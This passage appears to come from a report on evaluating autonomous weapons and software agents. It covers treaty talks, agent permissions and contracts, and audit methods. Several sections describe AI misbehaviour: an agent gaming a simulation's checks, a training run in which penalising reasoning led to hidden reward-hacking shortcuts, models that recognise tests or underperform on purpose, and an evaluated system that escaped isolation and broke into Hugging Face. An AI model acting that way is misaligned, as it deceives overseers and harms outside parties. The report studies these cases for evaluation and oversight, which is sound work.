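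The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour during the conference, though Jurist describes some of them only as open to negotiating. A UN resolution in October had won 163 votes (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), but voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty would.

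During the conference, the ICRC published *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended legal limits on the types of target for these weapons and on the duration, location and scale of their use. Such limits would make some of the design choices above requirements under international law. Until states agree on them, national legal reviews remain the main check before a weapon enters service.

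### The Minab school strike

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike.

US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. None of the reported causes comes from a published investigation.

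An evaluator can't determine the cause from this evidence, but can identify the records an investigation would need. One is the number of people checking targets. Suppose a force attacks 500 targets in a day, or about one every three minutes. A single team could hardly check each target for a school in that time, but 20 teams dividing the targets would have almost an hour for each. The investigation would also need the date of the intelligence about the building, and a record of who received any warning and whether that person could stop the strike. Without those records, the last person to approve the target could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

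### Decisions that fix who is exposed to a software agent

Software agents differ from robotaxis in two main ways. A company can run a million copies of an agent without building anything, and each customer can use it for something different. If a million copies each do 100 tasks a day, a fault that appears once in ten million tasks will appear about ten times a day. Using a second copy of the same model to check the first may not help much, because both can make the same mistake.

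DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening its error limits or removing the check that revealed the problem. The run would look successful but would mislead the scientists using the results. A human scientist who did this could lose a job or a reputation, but an agent has neither, so the people who deploy it have to limit what it can do.

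| Decision | Choice that exposes more people | Choice that exposes fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can change any file and submit any job | It can read the records but only propose changes |
| Isolation | It works on the live system, with internet access | It works on a copy, cut off from other networks |
| Reversibility | It deletes or pays immediately | It moves files to an archive or holds payments for a day |
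| Default approvals | It proceeds unless someone objects | Someone else must approve risky actions |
| Contract terms | The customer bears nearly all losses | The supplier pays for faults it could have prevented |

An agent's permissions limit whom it can affect, somewhat like a robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD). An agent that drafts a refund can embarrass one employee, while one that can send money from every account can harm all the company's customers. DeBardeleben argues that safeguards should increase with how much an agent can change and how hard its changes are to undo.

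More requests for approval do not necessarily make an agent safer. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. If it asks for approval of all 10,000, its tired user might catch only three of the ten. If it asks only about the 500 that seem riskiest, and these include eight of the dangerous ones, an attentive user who catches 90% of those would stop about seven. The developer chooses which actions need approval by default, but the user who clicks "approve" is likely to get the blame. DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action not be the only one to approve and audit it.

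Contracts can then leave the cost with the customer. Many software contracts limit the supplier's liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. If a customer pays $2,400 a year and the agent destroys records worth $200,000, this limit leaves the customer with nearly 99% of the loss. The loss may also harm the people described in the records, who never signed the contract. An evaluator should therefore read the contract alongside the design record.

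DeBardeleben points out that liability affects an agent only through the controls that people and organisations install beforehand. Some people would still say that making companies liable solves the problem, since nobody expects an autopilot to answer for its own mistakes. DeBardeleben agrees with them that liability belongs with people and organisations, but a company has less reason to keep a backup if its contract passes the cost of lost records to its customers than if it expects to pay that cost itself.

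### Google's accidental penalty

Developers train many language models by giving them tasks and automatically grading the results. A model can learn shortcuts that satisfy the grader without doing the task properly, such as writing code that works only for the test cases. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to look for shortcuts.

Google discovered that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during one training run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The detailed figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

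| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An evaluator who checked only whether the answers passed could have missed the problem completely, because shortcuts are meant to make answers pass. If they had also read the reasoning, they would have found much less open discussion of shortcuts and might have concluded that the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46.

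In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the numbers may not apply to larger runs. But the result shows why an evaluator needs to know which parts of a model's output its developer rewarded or penalised. Otherwise, the evaluator cannot tell whether a model that rarely mentions shortcuts takes few of them or has learned not to mention them.

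### Models that recognise evaluations

A test also becomes less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Developers now consider this in their assessments. For example, Google's assessment of whether Gemini 4 Argon could help people make chemical or biological weapons includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it has recognised a test, because some models can control what they write there. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not exist yet.

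Suppose an agent takes an improper action in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves properly in those. It would fail only 0.5% of tests. Passing 300 tests in a row would normally be good evidence of a failure rate below 1%, but this agent has a 22% chance of doing so. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate, which is a tenth of its failure rate in real tasks.

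Volkswagen's diesel cars caused the same problem by running more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses that scandal to show that developers can manipulate a benchmark. Volkswagen's engineers had written a rule for detecting tests, so investigators could look for it in the code. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no such rule in its code. Evaluators can make tests more like real work and compare them with records of real use, if the people in those records give permission.

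### An evaluation that endangered an outside company

Evaluations can themselves put people at risk. In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing for its ability to carry out cyberattacks escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben attributes the incident largely to human choices. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on isolation that failed.

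The system was looking for solutions to the benchmark and kept looking after the isolation failed, so DeBardeleben rejects the idea that it "went rogue". Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, which no person had directed individually. A better-behaved model might have helped, but an evaluator also has to find out how a test became able to affect systems outside it.

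Hansson's three roles fit the case well. OpenAI decided on the evaluation and stood to benefit from it, while Hugging Face was exposed to the risk without having agreed to it. A decision register for the evaluation could have listed outside companies as an affected group and the environment's isolation as an assumption to test. It could also have required OpenAI to stop the evaluation at the first sign of activity outside that environment.

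### Auditing deployed systems and chains of systems

Two proposals from 2026 would extend audits beyond a single test before release. The first, by Vadlamani and colleagues, is to monitor deployed AI systems statistically. An auditor would define a constraint, such as a maximum rate of unsafe actions, and keep estimating the probability that the system violates it. This resembles a robotaxi's safety performance indicators, but explicitly accounts for missing and uncertain data.

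The method works only if people agree on what to measure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether people in the US criminal justice system will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both sides had evidence, but they used different definitions of fairness. People agree even less on how to define safety for AI systems, so two auditors could monitor the same agent and disagree about whether it passed.

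In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026), the audit covers the chain of models, databases, filters and other services that make up an application. One example is a workplace chatbot for mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about late nights and deadlines, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employer then receives a formal report about a passing moment of stress. The employee bears the consequences, even though each component may have done roughly what its maker intended.

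| | Vadlamani and colleagues | Neumann and Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the audit | How often a deployed system breaks a set limit | How components affect one another |
| Best suited to finding | Behaviour that gets worse after release | Harm from a combination of acceptable parts |
| Evidence needed | A measurable limit and reliable records from service | Records from every company in the chain |
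| Main obstacle | Few agreed definitions of safe behaviour | No company sees or controls the whole chain |

The two proposals complement each other because monitoring could reveal that the chatbot sends too many reports, and tracing the chain could reveal why. Analysts already use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for this kind of interaction in cars, but they can draw a car's controllers before the car leaves the factory. An agent may choose its tools while it is working, so the chain can differ from one task to the next. The auditor then needs a log of the chain the agent used. Even white-box access to the model would not provide this log if the other companies kept their logs private.

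### Which parts of the driving method carry over

| Step | Weapons | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Find the decisions | Works well for profiles, thresholds, sensors and time limits | Works well for permissions and approvals, less well for behaviour learned in training |
| Judge the distribution of risk | Needs a comparison with not using the weapon, and separate treatment of intended harm | Needs a separate judgement for each use, because the affected groups differ |
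| Check development | Needs tests against an enemy who adapts | Needs tests that the model can't easily recognise |
| Argue safety | Needs a new argument for different targets or places | Needs an argument for each application, not just for the model |
| Audit | Possible, but states can keep the results secret | Possible, but may require access to several companies |
| Monitor results | Lacks reliable counts of civilian harm and its causes | Lacks agreed measures of use and records of who was harmed |

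Military secrecy is partly justified. Braun and colleagues note that publishing too much about a defence system could increase the threat to it. But a state could let a cleared auditor see the test results for each group without telling an enemy the threshold. It could also record how many civilians its forces expected to harm in each attack and compare that with what investigators later found.

The biggest gap for software agents is that they have no measure of use comparable to mileage. Waymo can compare its injuries per mile with the rate for human drivers. Counting an agent's tasks gives no such baseline, because one task may be correcting a spelling mistake and the next may be paying 5,000 employees. The people harmed may also not know that an agent was involved.

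Developers could start with actions that are easy to count and hard to reverse, such as payments. They could report how many payments an agent sent, how many went to the wrong account and how much of that money was recovered. They should list losses to the user separately from losses to other people, and compare the agent's error rate with that of staff making similar payments.
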